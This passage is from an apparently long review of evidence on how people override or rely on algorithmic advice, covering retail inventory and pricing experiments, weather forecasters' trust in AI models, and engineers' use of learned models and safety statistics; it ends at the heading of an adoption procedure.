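A firm can judge an override only by finding out what would have happened without it. A US car parts retailer did this in a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. It followed its merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. Its tool used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to identify parts that were not worth their shelf space. The merchants, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of the tool's choices and kept the parts, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

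Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, report that merchants’ overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range.

The researchers think the merchants had private information about the new parts. While cars are under warranty, dealers repair them with parts bought directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn early which parts are in demand. Merchants talk to the manufacturers regularly, while the tool had no sales history to work from. But every override here kept a part, so a simple rule of never removing a new part might have done just as well. Comparing the merchants' choices with that rule would show how much their contacts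 helped.

The merchants also had few chances to learn from their mistakes. Stock in this trade turns over about once a year, so a merchant who keeps a part may wait a year to find out whether it sells. If the store drops the part, a customer who needs it goes elsewhere, and the merchant may never hear about the lost sale. This is another case of selective feedback.

In a later experiment at a spare parts chain, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, 2025) found that profitability was 4.92% higher when merchants could adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm than when the system ran without their adjustments. Unless their effect on new products was enormous, the merchants must have helped with established products too. Only 521 of the 17,476 products listed in the web appendix were in the growth stage. If every product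 counts equally, adjustments to those 521 would have had to raise their profitability by about 165% to produce the whole gain.

The merchants may have done better this time because they contributed what they knew about demand and let the algorithm work out the stock, whereas in the earlier trial they overruled its final choice. But the two experiments also involved different decisions, so they don't prove that adjusting inputs is better.

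Kesavan and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts did not necessarily bring higher profits. Underestimating demand for an expensive part by one unit can cost a shop more than overestimating demand for several cheap ones. A firm that scored overrides only by forecast error could therefore discourage profitable ones.

The online fashion retailer Zalando tested overrides on a much larger scale. Its algorithms set prices, and category managers can replace them with lower ones. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these overrides made up about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. A manager may spot a trend that is not yet in the sales data. But managers choose the same discount for every country, while the algorithm can set a different one for each.

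The researchers rated each override in advance by comparing the predicted profit margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's price. In the first experiment, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, they blocked some of the poorly rated overrides, which raised profits. In the second, which covered 650,000 products in eight countries, they blocked overrides regardless of rating. This reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits.

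Overrides with good ratings increased profits, so the managers' judgement was worth having despite the second result. Blocking poorly rated overrides also appeared to increase profits, as in the first experiment, though this time the effect was not significant. Zalando could therefore do better by screening overrides than by allowing or forbidding them all.

These retailers could disregard an employee's decision at random because a mistake cost them only some profit, but a court could hardly do that with a judge's decision. Harris and Yellen cite two studies of judges who used risk-assessment tools in bail and sentencing decisions, and neither found evidence of better outcomes. Without random assignment, it is much harder to establish which of the judges' overrides were mistakes.

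### What override records leave out

The truck records show how hard it is to judge an override when a firm sees only the outcome of the option chosen. A repair usually prevents a breakdown, so nobody learns whether the truck would have broken down without it. Suppose technicians receive 1,000 alerts, repair 366 of the trucks and leave the other 634, of which 70 break down. At least two quite different situations could produce this record.

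| | Technicians choose at random | Technicians pick the riskiest trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks that would break down without repair | 110 | 200 |
| Breakdowns prevented by the 366 repairs | 40 | 130 |
| Breakdowns among the 634 trucks left alone | 70 (11%) | 70 (11%) |

In the first situation, the alerts are weak and the technicians add nothing to them. In the second, the alerts are nearly twice as informative and the technicians are good at choosing which ones to act on. An analyst who looked only at the trucks left alone would see an 11% breakdown rate in both situations.

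Records also don't show why someone overruled a tool. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied corporate IT support staff who solved technical problems both by their usual method and with a machine-learning tool that listed likely solutions. Only staff with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. Log files showed that the least and most experienced staff both tended to ignore its correct advice.

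Their reasons seem to have differed. Further analysis and interviews suggested that the least experienced staff couldn't tell when the advice was good. The most experienced were better able to judge it, but they trusted their own understanding of the company's systems more and felt more accountable if a suggested solution caused other problems. This is some evidence that accountability is a cause of experts' resistance, although it relies on people's own accounts of their motives. Training staff to assess the tool's suggestions might help the least experienced but would probably do little for the most experienced.

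An average can also hide differences between people. The 5.77% loss at the car parts retailer could mean that most merchants were slightly worse than the tool, or that a few were much worse while others beat it. The retailer would need to score many overrides from each merchant to decide who should keep the power to overrule the tool.

Override rates are an even poorer guide to trust. Merchants at the car parts retailer rejected more than half of the tool's choices, while Zalando's managers changed about 7% of prices, but this doesn't mean that Zalando's managers trusted their algorithm more. An average product category at Zalando contains about 39,000 products, and managers pick out the ones where they see most room for improvement. They may never have looked at many of the prices they left alone. Pricing managers then review the proposed changes in batches that can contain thousands of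 products, and check only whether the overall level of discount suits each country, so their approval is weak evidence that they agree with any particular price.

Agreement with the tool is no better a measure, because a professional may have made the same decision without it, as the truck technicians sometimes would have. These firms' records also can't establish algorithm aversion as defined here, because none of the firms offered its staff equally accurate recommendations from a colleague.

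A firm can remove some of this uncertainty by logging which recommendations a person opened and for how long. It can then at least separate those she considered from those she never saw. It could also occasionally insert a recommendation it knows is wrong, where following it would do no harm, and count how many people overrule it.

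## Weather forecasters, who can score the machine every day

A weather forecaster who warns of a storm soon finds out whether it came, because the warning doesn't affect the weather, whereas a truck technician who repairs an engine never learns whether it would have broken down. Weather services routinely score forecasts against measurements, a practice called verification. If experts discount machines mainly because they seldom learn how well the machines do, forecasters should be among the experts least likely to discount them.

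Forecasters can't provide a clean test of algorithm aversion as defined here, because the main rival to an AI weather model is another computer model, not a person. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, ran its first operational computer forecast in November 1965, according to its *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. Today's forecasters have spent their careers deciding when to follow such models, so they can show how experts who already depend on one kind of algorithm come to accept another.

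### How good AI weather models are now

A physics-based model uses equations for the movement of air, heat and water to calculate how the weather will change. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies global forecasts to national weather services, has run an AI model called the AIFS operationally since February 2025. In July 2025 it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. The ensemble runs alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025).

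The AI ensemble now outperforms the physics-based one on many measures, by as much as 25% according to ECMWF. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports better forecasts of temperature near the ground at every range, and of rainfall in the first half of the forecast period. The AI ensemble did worse on temperature at an altitude of roughly 16 kilometres.

AI models still mostly depend on physics-based systems for their training data and for the starting point of each forecast, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). In 2026 ECMWF upgraded both its AI and its physics-based systems and introduced its first AI forecasts of waves and snow cover. The Met Office has long used machine learning in parts of its forecasting, but no purely AI model contributes to its operational forecasts, according to its *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts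 lags behind existing methods*.

Even when forecasters can check forecasts every day, which system scores better can depend on what they check against. In the first days of a forecast, the AI ensemble could look worse than the physics-based one when ECMWF scored both against the physics-based system's own analysis. An analysis estimates the actual weather by combining measurements with a short forecast from the same model, so it can share that model's errors. When ECMWF scored both against measurements from weather stations and balloons instead, the AI's apparent disadvantage disappeared.

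### Whether the AI label puts forecasters off

There is little evidence that the label "machine learning" itself puts forecasters off. But researchers who develop weather tools have often thought that forecasters hesitate to adopt machine learning, and some blame its opacity.

For *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (2024), Wirz, Demuth and colleagues interviewed 29 US forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023 about experimental tools for predicting severe storms or coastal fog. They told 17 of the forecasters, chosen at random, that the tool used AI. The other 12 read the same technical details but heard it called "new guidance" until the end of the interview.

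None of the 12 forecasters said their opinion of the tool fell when they learned it was AI. Several didn't mind how a tool was built as long as it forecast well. Others became more interested, or wanted to know more about the tool's training data. One forecaster who had felt neutral to slightly negative about machine learning became more positive after seeing how much the tool resembled familiar ones.

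Several of the 12 had already guessed from its description that the tool was AI, so the comparison was not fully blind. Wirz and colleagues also acknowledge that opponents of AI may have declined to take part or withheld their objections from the interviewers.

Many forecasters worried that AI would replace them or push them out of the forecasting process. Meehl thought fears like this made experts reject formulas, but these forecasters said they would use whatever helped them protect the public. A public servant would probably tell an interviewer this anyway, so it is weak evidence against Meehl's explanation.

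Several forecasters also thought an AI tool would keep learning from its mistakes, but most such tools improve only when developers retrain them. Participants in the 2015 experiments expected a statistical model to learn less from mistakes than a person. If that expectation makes people less forgiving of a machine, the forecasters' belief could make them too forgiving.

A larger survey took place at the 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed, where forecasters and researchers try out new tools together. The 133 participants rated how much various factors mattered when they considered whether a product would be useful to them (McGovern, 2025, *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*). *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) found few differences between how participants judged machine-learning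 products and more traditional ones. Forecasters, researchers and academics differed more noticeably from one another over which factors decide whether a new product succeeds.

People can apply the same criteria to two tools and still hold one to a higher standard. A forecaster might say accuracy matters equally for both kinds of product, but want an AI model to be 10% more accurate before she switches to it. The survey's respondents had also chosen to spend time testing new tools, so it may have missed the most reluctant forecasters.

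### What raised forecasters' trust in a new tool

In *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) also had 16 of the 29 forecasters review how developers had built and scored one of two severe weather tools. Seven reviewed a tool that predicted large hail, and nine reviewed one that predicted what form storms would take, such as a single rotating storm or a long line.

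The forecasters rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10 after a short introduction. They then read about six of its features, said how each affected their trust, and rated the tool again.

| What they read about | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| How its forecasts had scored | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| The machine-learning technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Who developed it | 11 | 5 | 0 |
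| How the developers trained it | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| An interactive display of its forecasts (storm tool only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The data it used (hail tool only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| A comparison with official hail forecasts (hail tool only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Its output when applied to a different weather model (storm tool only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

First ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little about the tool. Final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were at least 7. Cains and colleagues found no meaningful difference between forecasters who had heard the tool called AI and those who hadn't.

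The scores raised trust most often, but a description of the technique raised it almost as often, even though a description isn't evidence that the forecasts are accurate. The forecasters may have grown more comfortable with the tool as they read about it. Many found its scores impressive, so the exercise can't show whether poor scores would have lowered their trust. Showing some of them poor scores with the same description would have tested this.

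The mixed reactions in the last row came from a weakness in the storm tool, which its developers had trained on the output of one weather model and then applied to another. Two forecasters trusted it less for this, which is sensible because a tool may do worse on data unlike its training data. Four trusted it more, some because they knew the second model well and the results looked right to them.

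A forecaster could rate a tool highly without being ready to use it. One raised her rating of the hail tool from 2 to 8 but said she would need her own experience with it to trust it further. Another said using a new tool once or twice would not be enough.

Norwegian forecasters wanted much the same. Remes, Køltzow and colleagues (2026), in *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*, held workshops with 50 forecasters in 2024 and 2025. At the Bergen and Oslo workshops, they asked what forecasters would need before they trusted AI forecasts as much as physics-based ones. The forecasters wanted AI models to perform at least as well and to be scored against both measurements and existing models. They also asked for case studies of extreme weather, information about the training data, and forecasts that made physical sense.

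Good scores alone would not have been enough for the forecasters either, because they wanted at least 6 to 12 months of testing alongside the existing models to see the AI in many kinds of weather. This resembles a shadow trial, in which an organisation runs a machine beside existing practice and scores both without acting on the machine's output. The Met Office already tests its upgrades this way before they go live.

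The Norwegians also criticized physics-based models, so these requests don't necessarily show resistance to AI in particular. Of their notes on how well the existing models forecast particular kinds of weather, 60% were negative, and in 81% they expressed confidence in their own judgement. They thought the models handled fog and cloud poorly, for example, and forecast winter cold spells as too mild.

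Several of these opinions matched weaknesses that verification reports had documented, which suggests that forecasters do learn about the models from daily outcomes. They said their most important source of this knowledge was experience on shift. But each workshop began with a presentation of recent scores, so some of the agreement may have come from what they had just heard.

### Why a good average score may not be enough

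Services usually score a forecast by comparing it with the measurement at each weather station. Remes and colleagues point out that this can penalise a forecast for being nearly right. Suppose 20 millimetres of rain falls on one of four neighbouring towns and the others stay dry. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error.

| | Town A | Town B | Town C | Town D | Error |
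|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rain | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | |
| Detailed forecast, one town out | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Smooth forecast | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8.7 |
| Forecast of no rain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The detailed forecast loses marks twice, for missing the downpour in Town B and for predicting one in Town C, so it scores worse than a forecast of no rain. But it is the only one of the three that would prompt a forecaster to warn the area about flooding, so she could reasonably prefer it to the smooth forecast, which scores best.

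In the 2024 testbed, which McGovern describes, participants rated seven-day forecasts from three AI models and from the GFS, the US weather service's physics-based global model. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, best on four, though the two models' average ratings were statistically similar. Participants favoured the GFS more often than it came out ahead on objective scores, probably because its forecasts contained more realistic detail.

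The test may also have favoured the GFS, because participants compared all the forecasts with the GFS's own analysis of what had happened. If they knew which model produced each forecast, their familiarity with the GFS could also have helped it.

ECMWF doesn't treat scores as decisive either. The second version of the AIFS scored worse than the first in some respects, notably in the Arctic, but ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* calls the upgrade the right step because the new version forecasts more variables and is more physically consistent. In the old version, for example, air rose and sank too fast near the top of the atmosphere. The new version corrected this, but ECMWF found that the greater realism did not directly lead to better scores.

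Average scores are also a poor measure of how a model performs in rare extremes, when warnings matter most. One US forecaster pointed out that a machine-learning model might have been trained on only one extreme event in a given county. He trusted physics-based models more in such cases, because a model not constrained by the laws of physics "could totally fall apart".

ECMWF trained its AI ensemble mostly on data from 1979 to 2022. An event that strikes a particular place once a century on average has only about a 36% chance of occurring there in a period that long. The model may still predict such an event well, because it can learn from similar events elsewhere. But daily scoring won't quickly show whether it does. A fair comparison may need hundreds of cases, and hundreds of severe storms in one region could take generations to accumulate.

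To get around this, forecasters would like to try a tool on past events they know well. Most of the 16 US forecasters considered this essential when learning to use a new tool, and one Norwegian forecaster wanted a way to look up how the models had done in similar weather. McGovern describes Extreme Weather Bench, a project that provides a standard set of past events for such tests, including the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

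A test on a past event is fair only if the model was not trained on that event. ECMWF's training data included the 2021 heatwave, so its AI could do well on that heatwave and still miss the next one. Forecasters would need to choose events from after the training period. They would also need to include ordinary days, because a test on heatwaves alone would not show whether the model predicts extreme heat too often.

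### Public confidence in AI forecasts

In 2026, the Met Office published a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults about physics-based forecasts and possible AI ones. The "very confident" figures come from TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*, and the others come from the Met Office.

| | Physics-based forecasts | AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 30% | 11% |
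| Confident using them for decisions | About 80% | About 40% |
| Think they are or would be accurate | About 78% | About 45% |
| Don't know how accurate they are or would be | Under 1% | About 20% |

TechRadar reports higher overall levels of confidence, 88% and 49%, but the gap is about the same.

Excluding people who had no opinion reduces the gap in perceived accuracy from 33 percentage points to about 22. Among the rest, about 56% thought AI forecasts would be accurate, compared with about 79% for physics-based ones.

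The remaining gap doesn't prove that respondents irrationally dislike AI. They had decades of experience with physics-based forecasts, while the AI forecasts were hypothetical and came with no record of accuracy. Edward Pope, who led the research, calls their reaction "rational scepticism". The Met Office plans to repeat the survey, which could show whether confidence rises as people gain experience with AI forecasts.

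The US forecasters were judging a particular tool whose scores they could see, while the public was judging only the idea of an AI forecast. Forecasters might have been just as doubtful if they had known as little, so these results don't show that laypeople are more averse to AI than forecasters are.

### From stated trust to reliance

These surveys and interviews can show what information people look for and which worries developers need to address, but not how far a forecaster would change her forecast after seeing the AI's, or whether that would be enough. As in other research on algorithm aversion, people's answers to hypothetical questions may differ from what they do when their judgement has consequences.

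People may misjudge what makes them trust a tool. Participants at the 2024 testbed rated knowing the developers as the least important factor in their trust in AI models. But when Cains and colleagues identified a tool's developers to 16 forecasters, 11 said this raised their trust. The groups and tools were different, so this is only a hint of such misjudgment.

People's confidence in forecasting methods is also a poor predictor of whether they will act on a forecast. When the Met Office issued a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, 96% of people in the area knew about it, and 97% of those said they had acted on it. Yet only 30% of adults in the national survey were very confident in the established methods behind such warnings. People who are only fairly confident in a forecast may still act on it when ignoring it could be dangerous.

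Weather services could measure reliance much more directly by comparing the forecasts that forecasters make before and after seeing the AI's advice. The change would show how much weight they gave the advice, and measurements over the next few days would show whether that was too much or too little.

A weather service could test for algorithm aversion by repeating this with archived weather that the forecasters didn't recognise. It would attribute the same advice, some of it badly wrong, to either an AI or an experienced colleague.

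## Adopting machine learning in high-stakes engineering

Engineers seldom get daily feedback on their predictions, as weather forecasters do. A bridge designer may work for forty years without seeing one of her bridges fail, so she can't judge a new model by waiting for failures. There is little direct evidence on how engineers treat machine advice in their own field, and most of it comes from studies of students.

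### Engineers and machine advice

In *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022) reanalysed an experiment in which 100 mechanical engineering students designed trusses, the triangular frameworks that support roofs and bridges. For each half-finished truss, a student chose the next change, aiming for the highest strength-to-weight ratio. The student then saw an AI's suggestion, accepted or rejected it, and learned whether the final choice had helped. Over the 20 problems the researchers analysed, the AI was right 80% of the time for half the students and 20% of the time for the others.

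Judging by their average score, the students got only about a third of their choices right before they saw the AI's suggestions, so those with the accurate AI had good reason to follow it. Yet better students relied on the AI about as much as weaker ones did (the correlations were −0.03 with the accurate AI and −0.04 with the inaccurate one). With 50 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate tendency for better students to rely on it less. More confident students tended to rely less on the AI, but only when it was inaccurate.

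*Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) summarises the original analysis of the same experiment. The students' confidence in the AI started high. It fell quickly when the AI was usually wrong but stayed stable when the AI was right 80% of the time, so an occasional error did not put them off. Even in this laboratory task, though, feedback was selective, because a student who rejected a suggestion found out whether her own choice had helped but not whether the AI's would have been better.

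Nandy and colleagues ran experiments on a decision closer to real design work. They asked 90 people, nearly all students and only five working professionals, to choose the better jet-engine bracket in each of 30 pairs. Some participants compared the brackets' weight and how far they bent under load, while others also considered manufacturing time. A simulated model suggested one bracket from each pair. One bracket was better overall in 21 of the pairs, and the model suggested that bracket in 15 of them (71%).

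In those 21 pairs, participants typically chose the suggested bracket 57% of the time with two criteria and 62% with three. Nandy and colleagues call this under-use because 71% of the suggestions were right. But people who ignored the suggestions would have agreed with them about as often. Participants picked the better bracket about 76% of the time. Someone that accurate who never looked at the suggestions would agree with them in 76% of the 15 pairs where the model was right and 24% of the six where it was wrong, or 61% overall. The researchers had no group working without suggestions, so they can't tell whether participants discounted the advice or made ordinary mistakes.

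The participants were also slightly more accurate than the model, and some of the choices counted as errors may have reflected different priorities. The model gave every criterion equal weight, whereas some participants put strength first because the bracket was for an aircraft. Such an engineer disagrees with the model about the goal, but might fully accept its calculations. In the nine pairs where neither bracket was better overall, participants given two criteria took the model's arbitrary suggestion 78% of the time, but those given three took it no more often than chance. Showing some participants an example of a similar bracket that the model would suggest had no detectable effect.

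Nandy and colleagues describe earlier design studies with mixed results. AI assistance improved drone designs by both self-described experts and non-experts, but seemed to hurt the best teams' performance in a truss task. Neither the truss nor the bracket experiment tested algorithm aversion as defined here, because neither compared the AI with a human advisor. Chacon and colleagues made that comparison, but the engineers in their experiment predicted exchange rates and temperatures.

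Evidence from maintenance comes from actual workplaces, but little of it measures reliance as closely as the truck technicians' records do. *A cross-sector analysis of human and organisational factors* (Golightly, Kefalidou and Sharples, 2017) draws on interviews with 13 experts, most of whom had worked on monitoring tools for industries such as rail, manufacturing and nuclear power. The interviewees thought success depended on designing a tool around a decision rather than around whatever data existed, paying for its upkeep, and building technical skill among its users. Most of them supplied tools rather than used them, so their accounts of users' reactions were second-hand. Still, their experience suggests that low use may have causes other than distrust. For example, a technician may trust the model completely but ignore an alert because nobody has budgeted for the repair.

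### Why an equation can seem safer than a learned model

Structural engineers already rely on equations that earlier engineers fitted to test data. Naser (2025), in *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models*, asks why they accept these equations but hesitate over learned models, which also find statistical patterns in data. One of his examples is Abrams' law, which predicts the strength of concrete from its ratio of water to cement by weight:

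strength = A ÷ B^(water ÷ cement)

For concrete that has cured for 28 days, Naser gives A as 96.55 and B as 8.2. A ratio of 0.4 gives a strength of about 42 megapascals, and a ratio of 0.6 gives about 27. Both constants come from experiments rather than the laws of physics. The law doesn't account for the type of stone or the temperature, and it overestimates the strength of very dry mixes, where some of the cement doesn't have enough water to react.

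Naser suggests that engineers accept such equations anyway because they can see how each quantity affects the answer, they learn the equations' limits in their training, and the profession has decades of experience with them. A learned model may offer none of this. But he argues that an equation fitted to data doesn't describe the underlying mechanism either, so a learned model for the same quantity needn't agree with it, and engineers should ask which of the two predicts better. He adds that explanation tools can show which inputs a model depends on most.

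This is a good answer to an engineer whose only objection is that a learned model lacks a physical basis, but it is a less convincing reason to treat the model and the equation alike. An equation with two constants can follow only a simple curve, so tests at a few ratios leave little doubt about its predictions in between. A model with thousands of parameters can fit the same tests and still predict something absurd for an untested mix.

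The long record of code equations is also hard to interpret, because engineers use them with safety margins. A building that stays up is evidence for the equation and the margin together. If a beam's calculated strength is twice the load it has to carry, the equation could overestimate the strength by 40% and the beam would still hold. The same margin would also protect against errors in a learned model that replaced the equation. A firm that cuts the margin because the model is more accurate gives up some of that protection, and should want much better evidence for the model first.

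Naser's account of engineers' motives is the informed opinion of someone in the profession. He did not survey engineers or test their behaviour in this work, so his account doesn't show how many engineers share these motives or how much each one matters.

### How engineers can check different models

Some engineering models are much easier to verify than others, so there is little reason to expect engineers to rely on them all equally. The last column below is inferred from evidence on other professionals and laypeople, not from studies of engineers.

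| Way of checking | Example | What the engineer finds out | Reliance one would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | A fast model of airflow over a car | Whether the estimate matches a full simulation | About right for the estimates she recomputes |
| Inspect | A model that flags bad welds | Whether the flagged welds are bad | Too little on alarms, perhaps too much on all-clears |
| Wait | A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand | The true demand, every day | About right on ordinary days, less certain on extreme ones |
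| Outcome hidden by the action | A part that a technician replaces before it fails | Seldom whether it would have failed | Driven more by costs and habit than by accuracy |
| Outcome too rare to observe | A prediction that a bridge won't collapse | Almost nothing | Driven by first impressions, colleagues and fear of blame |

Recomputing is a good way to check a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow simulation or physical test. *Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI* (Son, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) describes one that predicts the air pressure on a car's surface, which can take hours to simulate in detail. The researchers argue that engineers need to understand which features of the shape affect a prediction before they can trust it. They work for Siemens, which sells engineering software, and they didn't test this claim on engineers. In the maze experiments,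 people caught more of the AI's errors when checking was easy, so running the simulation may help an engineer more than an explanation would.

If she simulated every design, however, the surrogate would save her no time. Suppose she has 1,000 car shapes and each simulation takes four hours. She could let the surrogate choose the best ten and simulate only those, which takes 40 hours instead of 4,000. This protects her from a bad final choice but not from missing a better shape that the surrogate wrongly rejected. Simulating 20 of the rejected shapes at random would take another 80 hours and give her some idea of how often that happens. The simulation can also be wrong. If the surrogate was trained on the simulation's results, the two may share errors that only a wind tunnel test would reveal, much as a weather model can look too good when forecasters score it against its own analysis.

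Inspecting only the cases a model flags can also make it seem less accurate than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 welds are bad, and a model flags 18 of them along with 30 good ones. It has classified 968 welds correctly, but an inspector who opens only the 48 flagged welds finds that the model was wrong about most of them. She may come to ignore it, like the doctor who saw only the results of her biopsies. If she also opened 50 unflagged welds at random, she would probably find them all sound. Experts can also trust a model too much, since radiologists missed more cancers when an AI wrongly indicated that there were none. Inspection also needs to provide new evidence, because an inspector who looks again at the same X-ray of a weld may miss the same crack.

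Waiting to see whether a forecast was right works well for electricity demand, because each forecast can be scored the next day. As with the weather, a model's accuracy on ordinary days soon becomes clear, but its accuracy at extreme peaks takes longer to learn because those peaks are rare. Acting on a forecast can also make it look wrong. If the model predicts a record peak and the grid operator pays factories to shut down for the afternoon, demand stays low.

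A technician who replaces a part before it fails can still partly check the prediction by examining the part. A crack most of the way through the metal supports the prediction, and very little wear counts against it. The examination doesn't show exactly when the part would have failed, but it is much better than having no evidence about the outcome. Where a failure would be cheap and harmless, the firm could also leave a few randomly chosen parts in place to see when they fail.

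### When failures are too rare to count

Some failures are so serious that engineers need them to be extremely rare, and then even a perfect record proves surprisingly little. If a model fails with probability p in each independent case, the chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

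The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table also shows how long a firm with 200 cases a year would take to collect the evidence.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 200 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 years |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 150 years |

A single failure would raise the last requirement from about 30,000 cases to about 47,000. The cases must also be independent and similar to future ones, so testing the model on 30,000 copies of one bracket would provide little evidence of how it would perform on a new design. If the developers retrain the model, they should restart the count unless they can show that the new version behaves like the old one.

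Suppose the current method fails in 1 case in 10,000, each failure costs $20 million, and a new model would save $2,000 of work per case. The current method's failures cost an average of $2,000 per case, so the model is worth using only if its failures cost less than $4,000 per case. Its failure rate must then be below 1 in 5,000. An engineer would need 15,000 cases without a failure to show that. After 1,000 such cases, the engineer can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and at that rate failures would cost $60,000 per case.

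She can reject the model at this point without disliking machines. She would be algorithm-averse if she accepted a colleague's new method on equally weak evidence. For the comparison to be fair, any physical argument for why the colleague's method works must count as evidence too.

The rarity of failures doesn't justify every refusal to use a model, because the current method may not have a record of 30,000 cases without a failure either. An engineer who demands that record only from the model makes the mistake Dietvorst described, by holding the algorithm to a target while treating the human method as the default. She should compare the evidence for each method, including physical theory, laboratory tests and near misses.

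An independent check can greatly reduce the number of test cases a firm needs to show that dangerous errors are rare. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 100 estimates, and a separate test misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those errors. Then fewer than 1 in 10,000 estimates are dangerous and also get past the test. The firm could support the first figure with 300 estimates with no dangerous errors and the second with 300 deliberate errors that the test catches. It would need 600 cases, instead of the 30,000 needed to support the 1 in 10,000 figure directly. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the firm can be about 90% confident in the combined result.

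This works only if the test catches the model's real errors as reliably as the deliberate ones. If the model and the test use the same wrong figure for the strength of the steel, the test will pass estimates it should reject. Being able to check the model reassures a sceptical engineer. If the check is independent, it also lets her justify relying on a model whose own record could never be long enough to justify it.

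### Proofs about software

For software, a formal proof can replace the counting, because it covers every case that meets its assumptions. Such proofs have usually taken experts years, and those for the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. If AI can write them, they should take experts much less time.

As in mathematics, an engineer wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, but she would have to read the statement that was proved. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided it runs only one sequence of instructions at a time. The proof wouldn't cover larger inputs or a version that runs several sequences at once, and the program could still calculate the wrong load for a beam.

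A proof of this kind concerns ordinary software and doesn't show that a learned model's predictions are accurate. Similar proofs could still make a learned component safer to use. Suppose a learned controller sets the pressure in a test rig, and a short program blocks any command above 200 bar. A proof that the program always blocks such commands would hold whatever the controller's output. An engineer would still have to determine whether 200 bar is a safe limit.

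### What regulators and codes ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed rules for AI but had not finished them by September 2026. Its first proposal, from November 2025, sets general standards for AI systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance on more advanced automation, including operations where the human user may be absent.

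In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if its users fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output for safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

This is consistent with the arithmetic of rare failures, since strong evidence about the check can make up for weak evidence about the model. A surrogate that only suggests shapes for an approved simulation to test might not need qualification, but a model that sets the working life of an engine part with no further test probably would. Checking a random sample of outputs presumably falls short of full verification, but it can show how often the tool is wrong.

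The paper also suggests that regulators ask questions such as what the system should not do, whether its data represent the conditions it will meet, how it performs in abnormal and borderline cases, and how its operators will notice if its performance declines. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human in the loop is not enough. These are suggestions to other authorities rather than legal requirements.

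Structural engineers have less guidance on machine learning. In *The Engineer's Dilemma*, a review of the legal position, Naser (2025) reports that building standards such as ASCE 7 in the United States and the Eurocodes don't address it explicitly. Some codes allow any method that is at least as safe as the standard one. An engineer could use such a clause to justify a learned model by documenting its assumptions and tests, but the codes don't specify how to prove that the model is at least as safe.

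This uncertainty gives her a reason to avoid a model even if she believes it is more accurate. Naser points out that departing from a recognised standard can invite legal scrutiny after an accident, and that insurers may charge more or refuse cover. If the code equation is wrong, she can say that she followed accepted practice, a defence she would not have if she had used a model that was wrong. For her, approval from a code committee may matter more than another demonstration of accuracy. Naser describes proposals for independent benchmarks, like those engineers already use to validate structural analysis software, and suggests pilot programmes that begin with restricted uses.

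### A procedure for adopting a model

A firm can avoid many of these problems by deciding how to judge a model before anyone relies on it. Most of the evidence for the procedure below comes from retail, medicine and laboratory tasks, and it supports each step separately rather than the procedure as a whole.

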